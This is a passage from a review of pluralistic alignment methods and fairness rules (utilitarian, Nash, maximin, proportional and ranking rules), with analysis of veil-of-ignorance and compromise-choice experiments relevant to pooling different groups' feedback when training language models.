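In the worked example, each group's utility is an objective, and every group must get at least 6. X gives A, B and C utilities of 9, 5 and 1, and the nearest acceptable point is 9, 6 and 6. The gaps are 0, 1 and 5, so the new weights are 0 for A, one sixth for B and five sixths for C. At X, maximin training would put all the weight on C.

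When several groups have different target sets, the developer can choose between two aims. It can seek "consensus", the nearest point that satisfies every group at once, or minimise "malfare", a combined measure of how far the policy falls short of each group's target that gives the most weight to the groups furthest from their targets. If the required score c is the highest that any policy can reach, meeting the requirement is the same as maximising the power mean. A lower c makes the method behave more like a floor, because the method stops improving the policy once it reaches the target set.

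Xiong and Singh tested the projection method on Llama 2 7B with seven rounds of reweighting. With p at 0.5 and the objectives of harmlessness and helpfulness, it came closer to the target than three alternatives at all five weightings. It also beat an adapted version of MaxMin-RLHF in seven of ten tests with two groups. In a direct comparison on raising the lower of two rewards, the projection method did better for harmlessness and helpfulness, but MaxMin-RLHF did better for harmlessness and humour, where the lower of the two rewards was 1.15, against 1.10 for the projection method.

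Existing reward models, rather than people, rated the results, and the groups were just different settings of the formulas. The framework also assumes that groups agree about how funny or harmless a response is and differ only in how much they care about each quality. Raters who disagree about what counts as harmful would need separate reward models. The method's clearest advantage is that a developer can change a group's weights or requirement without retraining.

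### From welfare functions to rankings

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) compared the rules in an early experiment with human participants, reported in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write statements that a small group could agree on. Participants in the United Kingdom wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The model drafted 16 candidate statements, and a reward model used each person's opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each draft. A welfare function combined these predictions to select one statement. The researchers used welfare functions from the power-mean family, written with an inequality-aversion parameter equal to 1 − p.

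More than 70% of the time, groups preferred the utilitarian version's statements to those of models that had only been prompted. The researchers then ran a separate experiment with statements chosen by the utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules. No rule's statements scored best by that rule's own standard, as they should have if the choice of rule mattered. The only difference clearly beyond chance was that utilitarian statements had higher minimum agreement than maximin ones.

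Bakker and colleagues suggest that the utilitarian rule was already raising agreement among dissenters, which left little for the other rules to add. Other features of the experiment also made a difference hard to find. The drafts all came from a model trained to write consensus statements, so none was likely to resemble policy X. In the main evaluation, everyone in the group was on the same side for about half the questions. Maximin also relied on the reward model's lowest prediction for each draft, which is more vulnerable to error than the average. The result is good evidence that the rule matters little when the options are all compromises, but it doesn't show what happens when the options differ as much as X and Z.

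The successor to this system replaced welfare functions with a simulated election. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes this successor, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It converts each person's predicted scores into a ranking of the drafts and uses these rankings as votes. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system writes a revised set of drafts. In a test with 75 groups, participants preferred its statements to those of trained human mediators 56% of the time.

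*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, criticises the earlier approach for relying on interpersonal comparisons and possibly giving people a reason to exaggerate. The essay gives the Schulze method as an example of a suitable voting rule. This method uses the majority result for every pair of options, and an option that beats all the others always wins. Near-identical drafts don't split the vote, so the duplicates of Z that changed the Borda result wouldn't change this one.

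Rankings avoid interpersonal comparisons, but they also discard the information needed to protect group C. Policy X beats both Y and Z by 70% to 30%, so the Schulze method selects it no matter how badly C fares. In the Habermas Machine, the rounds of criticism, rather than the rankings, seem to have protected minorities. According to the essay, the first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave minority views more than their proportional share.

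A developer who has only rankings can still give extra weight to the worse-off. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, study rules that give each option a fixed number of points for every first place, second place and so on. They assume that voters' utilities are independent draws from a distribution that treats all options alike, and ask which points maximise expected welfare. The best points depend on p. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the utilitarian points for three options are 1, ½ and 0, which is the Borda count. For the Nash rule and a large electorate, their formula gives 1, ⅔ and 0, because the Nash rule puts more weight on avoiding last place.

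With Borda points, X scores 0.70 and Y scores 0.60. With the Nash points, Y scores 0.73 and overtakes X, although the rankings are the same. The points reflect only the utilities expected of a typical voter with those rankings, so the rule cannot detect a group's unusually strong dislike of its last choice.

### Influence in proportion to numbers

Every rule on the scale from average to minimum is meant to select the policy with the best pattern of utilities. Population-proportional alignment instead aims to give each group influence in proportion to its size. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), Kim, Zhang and colleagues start from a population in which slightly more than half prefer one response. RLHF without a drift penalty and Nash learning from human feedback both give that response every time, so a tiny shift in opinion would reverse the outcome. The researchers want the policy to give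 each response about as often as people rank it first.

One proposal sets two requirements for proportionality. The probability of each response must be at least a fraction α of the share of people who rank it first, where α = 1 means perfect proportionality. A group that misreports its preferences can raise the probability of its favourite only up to a limit that depends on the group's true size. In the strictest version, a group with 10% of the population can never raise its favourite's probability above 10% by misreporting.

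Random dictatorship, which uses the first choice of a randomly chosen person, meets both requirements perfectly. In the worked example it uses X 70% of the time, Y 20% and Z 10%. But pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to run it. Suppose 60% of people rank the policies X, Y, Z, 10% rank them X, Z, Y, and 30% rank them Y, Z, X. Every pairwise result is the same as in the worked example, but now 30% rank Y first and nobody ranks Z first.

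The method of Kim, Zhang and colleagues therefore works out which populations could have produced the comparisons, and builds a policy that suits them. The share of people who rank a response first can't be larger than the share who prefer it to any one alternative. In the example, that limits X to 70%, Y to 30% and Z to 10%. Because the shares add up to 100%, Y's must be between 20% and 30%. Unlike most maximin methods, this one doesn't require the developer to know who belongs to which group. An extra setting can shift the policy from proportionality towards an option that beats all the others.

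Perfect proportionality would give A an expected utility of 8.3, B 5.5 and C 2.3 in the worked example. The average is 7.1, lower than under X, and the minimum is well below Y's. The utilitarian rule, the Nash rule and maximin would each choose one of the three original policies instead. Some intermediate rules, such as a floor of 2 or a power mean with p at 0.3, would choose the proportional outcome. But the proportions don't depend on utilities. If X became disastrous enough for C, every rule that counts utilities would reject it, while the proportional policy would still use X 70% of the time. Proportionality makes most sense for matters of taste or opinion, where an answer that suits somebody else does little harm.

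### Is the parameter arbitrary?

A critic of hybrid rules can object that a developer has no basis for choosing between a λ of 0.6 and 0.9, or between a p of 0 and −5. Worse, a developer could try several values and keep the one that favours the model it already wanted to release.

Defenders can reply that the utilitarian rule and maximin are parameter choices too, with λ set at 1 and 0 respectively, or p at 1 and minus infinity. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) argues similarly that, in ordinary machine learning, even maximising an unweighted average, such as a classifier's accuracy, takes a position on how benefits should be distributed. This shows that a developer can't avoid choosing a setting, but not that every setting is equally justified. Harsanyi's theorem supports the sum but not a λ of 0.7, so someone who accepts its premises has grounds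 for treating the utilitarian setting as special.

The exact value may also matter less than the objection suggests. In the worked example, Y wins across wide ranges of λ, p and possible floors. A developer could publish those ranges, which would make a convenient choice harder to hide.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues build on this idea with a "portfolio", a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every p from minus infinity to 1. Their algorithm finds the best policy for a very low p, then searches for a higher p up to which that policy still achieves, say, 90% of the best possible score. It finds the best policy at that higher p and repeats the process until it reaches 1. Power means never fall as p rises, so the algorithm can check a whole interval by comparing the policy's score at the lowest p with the best possible score at the highest.

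The number of policies needed grows at most in proportion to

ln(κ) / ln(1/α)

where κ is the ratio of the highest possible reward to the lowest, and α is the required fraction of the best score. The number of people or groups doesn't appear in the formula. In the worked example, Y alone achieves at least 83% of the best score at every p, and Y and Z together achieve at least 92%.

The researchers tested portfolios on a simulated taxi service, a simulated disaster-relief problem and a maternal-health phone programme in India. None of the three needed more than 10 policies to get within about 1% of the best score at every p. For the health programme, a single policy achieved 92% of the best score and two achieved 98%. The full algorithm can take a lot of computation, since finding seven policies for the health programme meant solving 69 optimisation problems. A faster version solved only seven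 and achieved 99%. For a language model, each of those problems could be a separate training run, although blending existing policies, as Xiong and Singh do, might reduce the computation.

Someone must still choose the final policy from the portfolio, but they can compare what a few actual models do for each group, which is easier to judge than an abstract value of p. The portfolio covers only disagreement about p. If people also disagree about how to define the groups or measure their utilities, the developer would need a new portfolio for each definition or measure.

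## Experiments on choosing a principle without knowing one's position

People who know which group they belong to have a reason to favour whichever rule suits that group, whether it is the utilitarian rule, maximin or a hybrid. In the worked example, members of group A would favour the utilitarian rule and members of group C would favour maximin. If a developer asked them which rule is fairer, their answers might only reflect those interests.

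Experimenters try to remove this bias with a version of the veil of ignorance. They show people what each position would receive under each principle, let them choose a principle, and then assign the positions by lot. In many experiments, a control group learns its positions before choosing, so the researchers can measure the veil's effect.

Harsanyi expected people behind a veil of ignorance to maximise the average, which means choosing X in the worked example. Rawls expected them to protect the worst-off and so choose Z.

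Participants in these experiments know much more about themselves than people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would. They know their sex, their abilities and how they feel about risk, and they usually know the odds of each position. Rawls's argument for maximin depends partly on people not knowing those odds. When researchers tell participants the odds, the experiment is closer to Harsanyi's thought experiment, and if participants then reject maximin, a follower of Rawls can reply that Rawls's conditions weren't met.

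### Groups that had to agree

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report a series of experiments in which groups of five students chose a principle for distributing income. The students first read about four principles and worked through a practice problem with four possible distributions. Each distribution had five income classes. If the classes are equally large, every principle picks a different distribution:

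| Distribution | Lowest income | Average income | Gap between highest and lowest | Principle that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $21,600 | $20,000 | Highest average |
| 2 | $13,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 | Highest average with a gap of at most $15,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $21,200 | $17,000 | Highest average with a floor of $14,000 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $18,200 | $6,000 | Highest floor |

In the basic version, each student then passed a test, chose principles in four such problems and drew slips that assigned an income class. Every $10,000 of income paid one real dollar. The group then discussed which principle to adopt with more money at stake, usually for about 25 minutes, and voted by secret ballot. Members didn't know the available distributions or the class they would draw. If they couldn't agree unanimously, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

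Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about three in four chose the highest average with a floor. Ten chose the highest average without a floor, and only one chose the highest floor, which is the maximin rule. The pattern was similar at universities in Canada, the United States and Poland, which then had a communist government. Seven other groups failed to agree, all in Poland, where the organisers had mistakenly ended sessions at the first deadlock.

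Frohlich and Oppenheimer had expected a mixed principle to win. They cite a theoretical result by Roger Howe and John Roemer implying that moderately cautious people behind a veil of ignorance will choose an income floor and otherwise leave incomes alone. In the transcripts, students also gave reasons other than caution. They didn't want anyone to go without food or housing, but they worried that a high floor would weaken the incentive to work, and several disliked the idea of a ceiling on their own earnings.

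The choice of a floor rule doesn't show how much protection the groups wanted, because that depends on where they set the floor. In North America the average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300, a little above the poverty line used in the experiment, while Polish groups averaged $19,700. In the practice problem, all four distributions meet a floor of $11,000, so the rule would pick distribution 1, just as maximising the average does. These groups were guarding against very low incomes, and many of them might have accepted a policy well on the utilitarian side of Y.

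The need for unanimity may also have helped the floor rule. A group split between the highest average and the highest floor can bargain over the size of a floor, while the two pure principles have nothing to adjust. But a limit on the gap between rich and poor is also adjustable, and few groups chose it. *Choosing Inequality* (Wolf and Lenger, 2013) reports a similar result from an experimental democracy, where participants generally accepted stark inequality if there was a strong income floor.

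### Insurance or concern for others

Someone who chooses an income floor behind a veil of ignorance may want to protect other people or may just fear drawing the lowest income. Harsanyi's followers have used this point to argue against maximin. People who care only about their own payoff will always choose maximin only if they are infinitely risk-averse.

Hörisch (2008), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, separated the two motives with a game. One player, the dictator, has 12 euros and may transfer some of it to a receiver who has nothing, but half of any transfer is lost. Transferring nothing gives the highest total, 12 euros. Maximin requires a transfer of 8 euros, which leaves each player with 4 and cuts the total by a third.

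The participants were 167 students in Mannheim. Some knew they were the dictator when they chose a transfer. Others chose before a draw that gave them either role with equal probability. Everyone also made the choice alone, with the same draw and possible payoffs but nobody in the other role, so a transfer only insured them against drawing the worse position.

| Average transfer | Known dictator | Behind the veil with another person | Same risk, alone |
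|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2.4 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Men | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| All | 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

The veil more than doubled the average transfer, but most of that transfer would have occurred without anyone else to benefit. Adding a second person raised the average only from 3.1 to 3.5. The increase came from women, and Hörisch found no significant change among men. Across their own two decisions, 35% of participants transferred more when another person was present, 44% transferred the same, and 21% transferred less, presumably to avoid wasting money.

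Only 14% chose the equal split behind the veil, about half as many as chose the highest total. Most of the others chose something in between. However, 14 people chose equality when another person was involved but did not fully insure themselves when no one else was. The group is small, but its choices are evidence against the claim that only extreme fear of risk could lead someone to maximin.

The difference between women and men rests on only 40 women in the veil condition. In the published article, which appeared under the author's later name, Schildberg-Hörisch (2010) concludes more generally that many participants chose more equal allocations both as insurance and because they cared about equality. For a developer, this means that choices behind a veil reflect people's caution as well as what they think is fair to others. In this game, caution explains more of the average transfer than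 concern for the other player does.

### Veils that favour the greater good

In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) report what looks like the opposite result from seven experiments with 6,261 participants. One used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing one person off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people, so their chance of survival would be five in six if the person was pushed and one in six if not. They said whether they would want the person pushed, and then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, in which they were not involved.

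People who had done this exercise were more likely to approve of pushing than people who hadn't. The effect also appeared in a medical dilemma and in decisions about self-driving cars, and the exercise led people making real donations to favour a more effective charity. In one of the self-driving car experiments, the control group also thought about probabilities, but imagined a 90% chance of being the car's single passenger and a 10% chance of being one of nine pedestrians. The veil group, which imagined an equal chance of being each of the ten people, still made more utilitarian judgements afterwards than the control group, so thinking about probabilities can't account for the whole effect.

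Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, take these findings as further support for consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. But the footbridge dilemma tests the utilitarian rule against a ban on using someone's death to save others, not against maximin. Somebody dies whether or not anyone pushes, so the worst outcome is the same and maximin ranks the options equally. Leximin breaks the tie in favour of pushing, because one person dies instead of five. Approval of pushing is therefore evidence against the ban, but it doesn't show that people would sacrifice group C to raise an average.

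### Why the results differ

Support for maximin has also varied widely across experiments on dividing money. According to Hörisch's review, about 20% of participants made choices compatible with maximin in two studies that asked people to choose between societies. The share was 52% in a 1979 experiment on dividing a small reward. In a 1993 study with no payment and compulsory participation, it was between 65% and 83%, depending on how closely income followed merit.

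Part of the explanation is probably that protecting the worst-off can reduce the total amount of money. The equal split in Hörisch's game destroyed a third of it, which is a strong reason to stop short of full equality. The available options also matter. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students could choose a floor and set its level, and few of them then wanted maximin or the average alone. When those two are the only options, a person who would have chosen a floor is counted as a supporter of one or the other. Paying people may also reduce support for equality, since generosity behind the veil could then cost them money.

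How experimenters describe the veil also affects participants' answers. Huang and colleagues note that they gave participants even odds, while Rawls assumed that the odds were unknown. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno et al., 2023) tested separate conditions based on Rawls and Harsanyi in dilemmas about self-driving cars. The veil influenced moral reasoning, but its effect seemed to depend on the order in which participants received information. Participants were also less utilitarian when personally involved.

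Philosophers disagree about whether people behind the veil of ignorance should assume equal odds of ending up in each position. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, a 2024 reply to Lara Buchak, Weithman calls the assumption untenable. Buchak used a version of it to defend weight-ranked utilitarianism, which is related to the rank-weighted hybrid rules. If Weithman is right, an experiment that assigns positions by a fair lottery builds in a contested premise. A developer who tells participants they have a 10% chance of joining group C makes a similar choice, because people who don't know the group's size may worry more about ending up in it.

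### A harvesting game with an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied the method to principles for AI. They recruited 2,508 UK residents for five online studies, excluded those who failed questions about the instructions, and analysed the answers of the remaining 2,101.

Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus. The four fields differed in how densely trees grew, so some players could harvest far more than others. An AI assistant would add to the harvest, and the participant chose the principle it would follow. Under the maximising principle, the assistant collected as many trees as possible, which meant working in the richer fields. Under the prioritarian principle, it helped the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. Participants behind the veil chose before learning which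 field they had, and the control group chose afterwards.

The other three players were bots, but participants believed they were people, except in study 4. Participants also expected their bonus to depend on their harvest, so they had a real but small financial incentive when they made their choices. The researchers eventually paid everyone the maximum harvesting bonus, which was £1.50 in the basic version.

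| Study | People analysed | Set-up | Odds ratio for choosing the prioritarian principle, veil against control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Game described on screen | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 776 | Same, with a larger sample | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 707 | Participants moved a figure around and harvested in real time | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 213 | As study 1, but participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
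| 5 | 196 | As study 1, but with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant difference (p = 0.21) |

An odds ratio compares the odds of a choice in two groups. If half of the control group chose the prioritarian principle, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% did so behind the veil, and a ratio of 9.3 would mean 90%. Studies 2 and 3 give the most reliable estimates because they were much larger and were preregistered. Study 1's ratio of 9.3 is probably too high, since study 2 used the same procedure with almost four times as many people. Overall, most participants behind the veil told the assistant to help the worst-off.

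In study 5, people saw bar charts of what each principle would do, without a description in words. Weidinger and colleagues infer that people need a verbal statement of a principle to reason about it morally. They may be right, though the descriptions alone can't explain the results of the other studies, because the control groups read them too. But study 5 was too small to show that the effect disappears without words. Even if it had found the same odds ratio as study 2, its interval would have run from roughly 0.9 to 7.8, which includes 1, the value for no effect. Developers who plan to present rules to the public as charts or formulas should still allow for the possibility that the presentation affects the answers.

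### Keeping a principle after learning one's position

Rawls hoped that people would stand by their chosen principle once they knew their position. To test this, Weidinger and colleagues assigned each participant a new random field after the harvest and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping their principle.

The revealing cases are participants who had benefited from their principle in the original round but would receive no help from it in their new field. They were more likely to keep it if they had chosen it behind the veil, with odds ratios of 8.6 in study 1, 3.8 in study 2 and 3.3 in study 3. The researchers found no significant difference in studies 4 and 5.

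In study 2, the effect came entirely from one of the two principles:

| Original choice | Kept it, veil group | Kept it, control group |
|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
| Maximise the harvest | 29% | 33% |

Weidinger and colleagues conclude that reasoning behind the veil makes a prioritarian choice more durable. But part of the gap between 66% and 30% could arise even if the veil changed nobody's mind. Suppose 30% of people always want to help the worst-off and everyone else follows self-interest. In the control group, everybody with a poor field chooses the prioritarian principle, and only the committed 30% keep it after moving to a rich one. Behind the veil, self-interested people can't tell which principle will benefit them. If half of them pick the prioritarian one, then 65 of every 100 people choose it, 30 committed and 35 self-interested. Among those who turn out to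 have a rich field, only the committed will keep it, which is 30 out of 65, or 46%.

In this example, the veil raises the figure from 30% to 46% only by keeping some self-interested people out of the prioritarian group. The actual figure was higher, so the veil may also have changed people's views. The experiment can't measure the size of any such change because it didn't record which principle people held before the veil. The answer to a single hypothetical question a few minutes later is also little evidence of whether they would answer the same way on another day.

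### Fairness, risk and politics

The researchers asked participants to explain their choice in their own words, and raters who didn't know which condition each participant was in marked the explanations that mentioned fairness or equality. Participants behind the veil gave such explanations more often in every study except study 4, where the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among people behind the veil in study 1, mentioning fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in which principle they chose. Attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%, a liberal–conservative scale for 2.5% and a left–right scale for 1%. The other studies showed a similar pattern.

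People who mentioned fairness were also more likely to keep their principle when it no longer benefited them. In study 2, their odds of keeping it were nearly five times those of people who didn't mention fairness.

The results on political affiliation are encouraging for a developer who needs a principle that people of different parties could accept. The comparison between fairness and risk is less convincing. Participants explained their choices after making them, and "fair" is the natural word for a principle that helps the worst-off, so the 51% may partly measure the choice itself again. Risk attitudes came from a general questionnaire, which may not predict well how cautious someone will be in a particular game. Hörisch measured caution using the same payoffs that people faced behind the veil, and found that caution mattered a good deal.

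Study 4 gives another reason for doubt, because the veil moved participants towards the prioritarian principle even though they knew that no other person would benefit from the assistant's help. Insurance easily explains this, but a habit of thinking about fairness could too. Many of these participants mentioned fairness, although less often than those in study 2 who believed they were playing with people.

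### From harvesting trees to weighting feedback

Google DeepMind (2023) suggested that the findings could help researchers and policymakers select fair principles for an AI assistant. The researchers called the study "only a part of the puzzle" in PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023). They wanted tests with other uses of AI and in other regions and cultures.

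The most serious gap for choosing a pooling rule is that participants could choose something like X or something like Z, but not the hybrid, Y. Someone who wanted the largest harvest as long as nobody did terribly had to pick whichever principle seemed less bad. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's results suggest that there could be many such people. Weidinger and colleagues' results show that a veil moves people towards favouring the worst-off, but not how far they would go if they could choose a compromise. They recommend testing floors in future work.

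The prioritarian principle was also milder than maximin. In the real-time version, the assistant mainly helped either the two poorer fields or the two richer ones, so each principle benefited half the group. People who would help the poorer half of a group of four might not accept maximin, which can let a tiny group determine the policy for everyone else.

The assistant also didn't pool anyone's feedback. It handed out trees, which everybody wanted, and some players had fewer because of a poor field they hadn't chosen. Group C in the worked example has a low utility under X because its members want different answers than A's members do, not because they started at a disadvantage. Many people think bad luck gives someone a claim to help, but they may feel differently about an unusual taste in chatbot answers. They may feel differently again if C's members need medical information in a language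 that X handles badly.

An experiment closer to the developer's problem would show people actual answers to prompts from policies like X, Y and Z, and have them judge the policies before learning which group's needs they would have. It would also vary why C's utility is low, how large C is, and whether participants know its size.

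## Experiments that ask people to find the best compromise

Researchers can ask people to choose an outcome that affects only others, instead of putting them behind a veil of ignorance. Participants choose between drinks, health policies or sums of money, and the researchers work out which rule best predicts their choices.

### A drink for two guests

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked people to imagine managing a hotel and serving one drink to two guests. A table gave each guest's enjoyment of four drinks as a number. In one problem, the drinks had these values:

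| Drink | Less happy guest | Happier guest | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 40 |
| 3 | 4 | 11 | 15 | 44 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 14 | 24 |

Maximin picks drink 2 and the utilitarian rule picks drink 3. Drink 4 gives one guest the most enjoyment, and drink 1 leaves the smallest gap in enjoyment between the guests. Gates and colleagues tested these four criteria but not the Nash rule, which would also pick drink 3.

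Each participant solved 20 such problems. The researchers scored every drink on the four criteria and divided each score by the best available in that problem. They assumed the chance of choosing a drink rises exponentially with a weighted sum of its scores, and found the weights that made each participant's choices most probable.

Maximin had the largest average weight in every version of the task. It best described the choices of 83% of the 36 people who did the basic version, and of 63% to 83% of people in three versions where a robot served the drink. With weights fitted to half the participants and half the problems, the model predicted 73% of the other participants' choices in the remaining problems, compared with 25% for guessing.

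When the researchers fitted one set of weights to everybody's choices in these versions, maximin got a weight of 1 and the other criteria got 0. People may still have considered the sum. The weights had to add up to 1, which limits how strongly the model can favor any one option. Even with all the weight on maximin, the model gives drink 2 only a 33% chance of being chosen. A model with this limit tends to give the leading criterion all the weight, even when people also care about the others.

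Another 33 people learned that they were one of the two guests, but not which one. Maximin best described the choices of only 48% of them, and the pooled weights were 0.52 for maximin and 0.48 for the sum. Other participants often explained their choices with words like "fair" and "balanced", while this group wrote more about gambling or playing safe. The differences between the five versions weren't statistically significant, so the shift is only a tendency. Nobody's pay depended on the drink, either.

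The veil may have had the opposite effect in Weidinger and colleagues' harvesting game because the comparison groups differed. People in that game's control group knew which rule would benefit them, whereas Gates and colleagues compared people behind the veil with outsiders who had nothing to gain. A veil could make people protect the worst-off more than self-interested players do, but less than neutral outsiders do.

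A second experiment let 45 people serve two or three drinks in a row to the same guests. Maximin applied to each drink separately best described the choices of between 38% and 62% of participants. Applied to the guests' total enjoyment over all the drinks, it best described the choices of 87% of those who served two and 71% of those who served three. Participants seem to have let one guest do badly in one round and made up for it in another. This result supports averaging each group's utility over many responses before applying a rule.

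### Health proposals for three groups

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested the rule that the drink study left out. Participants chose the "best compromise" among three hypothetical proposals from a local health department. The proposals would cut costs, waiting times or travel times, or add years of life, and the size of the benefit varied across three groups of 33 people.

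In the main set of problems, every outcome was 1, 51 or 101. The sum and the product can then rank two proposals in opposite orders only when one gives two groups 101 and the third group 1, while the other gives every group 51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), and the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw an area chart that represented the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volumes represented the product, or both. Each version produced 216 answers to problems where the two rules disagreed:

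| Charts | Nash rule's choice | Utilitarian rule's choice | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) | 63 (29%) |
| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) | 25 (12%) |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) | 33 (15%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) | 34 (16%) |

The answers without charts are less reliable. Of these, 63 went to a proposal that neither rule favoured, compared with the 72 that would have done so if people had guessed. In other problems, where both rules favoured the same proposal, 42% of answers without charts picked it, compared with 73% with the area chart.

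Moore and colleagues designed the area chart to display the sum, so they found it striking that it increased support for the Nash rule. But a bar chart also makes equal outcomes easy to see, and in these problems the Nash rule and maximin both chose the perfectly equal outcome. The answers are therefore strong evidence against the utilitarian rule, but they can't show which other rule people were following.

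A second set of problems used random outcomes from 1 to 101, and people again favoured the Nash rule over the sum. Moore and colleagues also report a strong preference for the Nash rule over maximin. Only this second set could properly test that preference, because when every outcome is 1, 51 or 101, the proposal with the largest product never has a lower minimum than any other proposal.

Even then, rejecting maximin doesn't show that someone follows the Nash rule. Suppose one proposal gives the groups 20, 90 and 90, and another gives them 25, 30 and 30. Maximin picks the second because the worst-off group gets 5 more points, even though the total is 115 points lower. The Nash rule and the utilitarian rule both pick the first.

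The researchers also tried a sum with a penalty for inequality, at 11 penalty strengths. At two of those strengths, this rule gave the same result as the Nash rule in every problem, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two rules.

The choice between sum and product may seldom matter in practice. Moore and colleagues applied both to three existing datasets and counted how often they disagreed:

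- 1,521 of 98,694 cases (1.5%) in Value Kaleidoscope, which lists values for and against actions in everyday dilemmas
- 3 of 291 cases (1.0%) in NLPositionality, which records how acceptable different demographic groups find various behaviours
- 89 of 12,600 cases (0.7%) in Moral Machine, a survey about whom self-driving cars should save

The researchers treat these figures as rough because the count depends heavily on how they turn opinions into numbers. In their examples from Value Kaleidoscope and Moral Machine, every outcome lies between 1 and 2, so nobody can be more than twice as well off as anybody else, and multiplying utilities gives nearly the same ranking as adding them. The two rules disagree in the worked example, where A's utility under X is nine times C's.

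### The poorest person or the size of the gap

Someone who rejects the option with the largest total may want to help whoever has least, or may dislike large gaps. The distinction matters because making the rich poorer narrows a gap without helping anyone.

Ueshima and Kameda (2021), in *Reducing variance or helping the poorest?*, tried to separate the two motives. Thirty-six students at the University of Tokyo chose between two ways of dividing money among three strangers in 48 problems. One division always had the larger total, and the other had a higher minimum and a smaller spread. The researchers paid the strangers according to one of the choices, picked at random.

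Participants gave up the larger total 73% of the time. Ueshima and Kameda compared two explanations of these choices. In the first, people trade off the total against the lowest payment, and in the second, they trade off the average against the variance. The choices were 65 times as probable under the first explanation.

Mouse movements supported the same conclusion. The researchers divided each movement towards an answer into 101 steps. The difference between the two minimums began to shift the cursor towards the more equal division at about step 29, roughly half a second after the problem appeared. The difference in spread had no such effect until about step 54.

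The effects of the minimum and the spread are hard to separate cleanly, because problems with a large difference in minimums also tended to have a large difference in spread (a correlation of 0.49). The screen also labelled the lowest payment "Minimum", which may have drawn attention to it. Still, the better explanation is a hybrid rule, close to the weighted mixture of the average and the minimum. Participants cared a lot about the poorest person but also considered the total.

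People sometimes choose an equal division even when an unequal one would give everyone more. Gates and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Herreiner and Puppe in which participants distributed several items among three people. They chose a division worth 45 to each person over one worth 48, 60 and 52. Gates and colleagues suspect that the task partly explains this choice, because participants had to add up the values of different items and may have missed the better division.

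### Sharing out pain

In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Zoh, Kim and colleagues asked people to distribute harm instead of benefits. In Seoul, 68 participants first spent 20 seconds on a painful ice-water test, then made 150 choices about how long other people would have to endure it. They could give one person a long spell, or give three or four people shorter spells that usually added up to a longer total time.

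Participants believed that the researchers might carry out one of their choices on real people, though nobody was actually harmed. They chose to harm the group rather than the individual 59% of the time, and on average accepted 68 seconds of extra total harm to spare one person from suffering the most. Participants could accept a default option by not pressing a button, but they didn't generally prefer to do so, which suggests that they were protecting the individual rather than avoiding responsibility for causing harm.

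The best-fitting model has two main parts. One is a weight α on the harm to the worst-off person, with 1 − α on the total. The other is the extra time that the participant thinks one person can reasonably bear. On average, α was 0.95 and the tolerance was about 10 seconds, though the tolerance varied widely between people. The model favours the group when

0.95 × (extra seconds for the one person − 10) > 0.05 × (extra seconds in total)

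Suppose the choice is between 70 seconds of harm for one person and 50 seconds for each of four people. The individual would bear 20 seconds more than each member of the group, but choosing the group adds 130 seconds in total. The left side is 9.5 and the right side is 6.5, so the model favours giving the harm to the group. If the individual's time were 60 seconds, the left side would be zero and the model would favour giving the harm to the individual.

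This is close to maximin but ignores small differences. That tolerance leads people to accept some extra harm to one person, which partly explains why the 59% looks low beside a weight of 0.95. Zoh and colleagues call for larger samples and warn against generalising from South Korea to other cultures.

### Combining rankings

Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, studied how people choose for others when, like many developers, they have only rankings to guide them. Students acted as planners for groups of five. In most decisions, they assigned work tasks to online workers after seeing how each worker ranked three options. For one planner in four, one of the decisions applied to a real group of workers, but nobody knew which.

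The researchers compared each planner's choices in 17 problems with the choices that 22 rules would produce. Most planners behaved as if they gave each option points for its place in every worker's ranking. With three options, such a rule gives 1 point for first place, s for second (½ in the Borda count) and 0 for last.

More than 60% of planners gave second place more than half a point. The two most common rules were the Borda count and one that gives second place just under one point, which mainly avoids options that people rank last. Few planners followed the majority.

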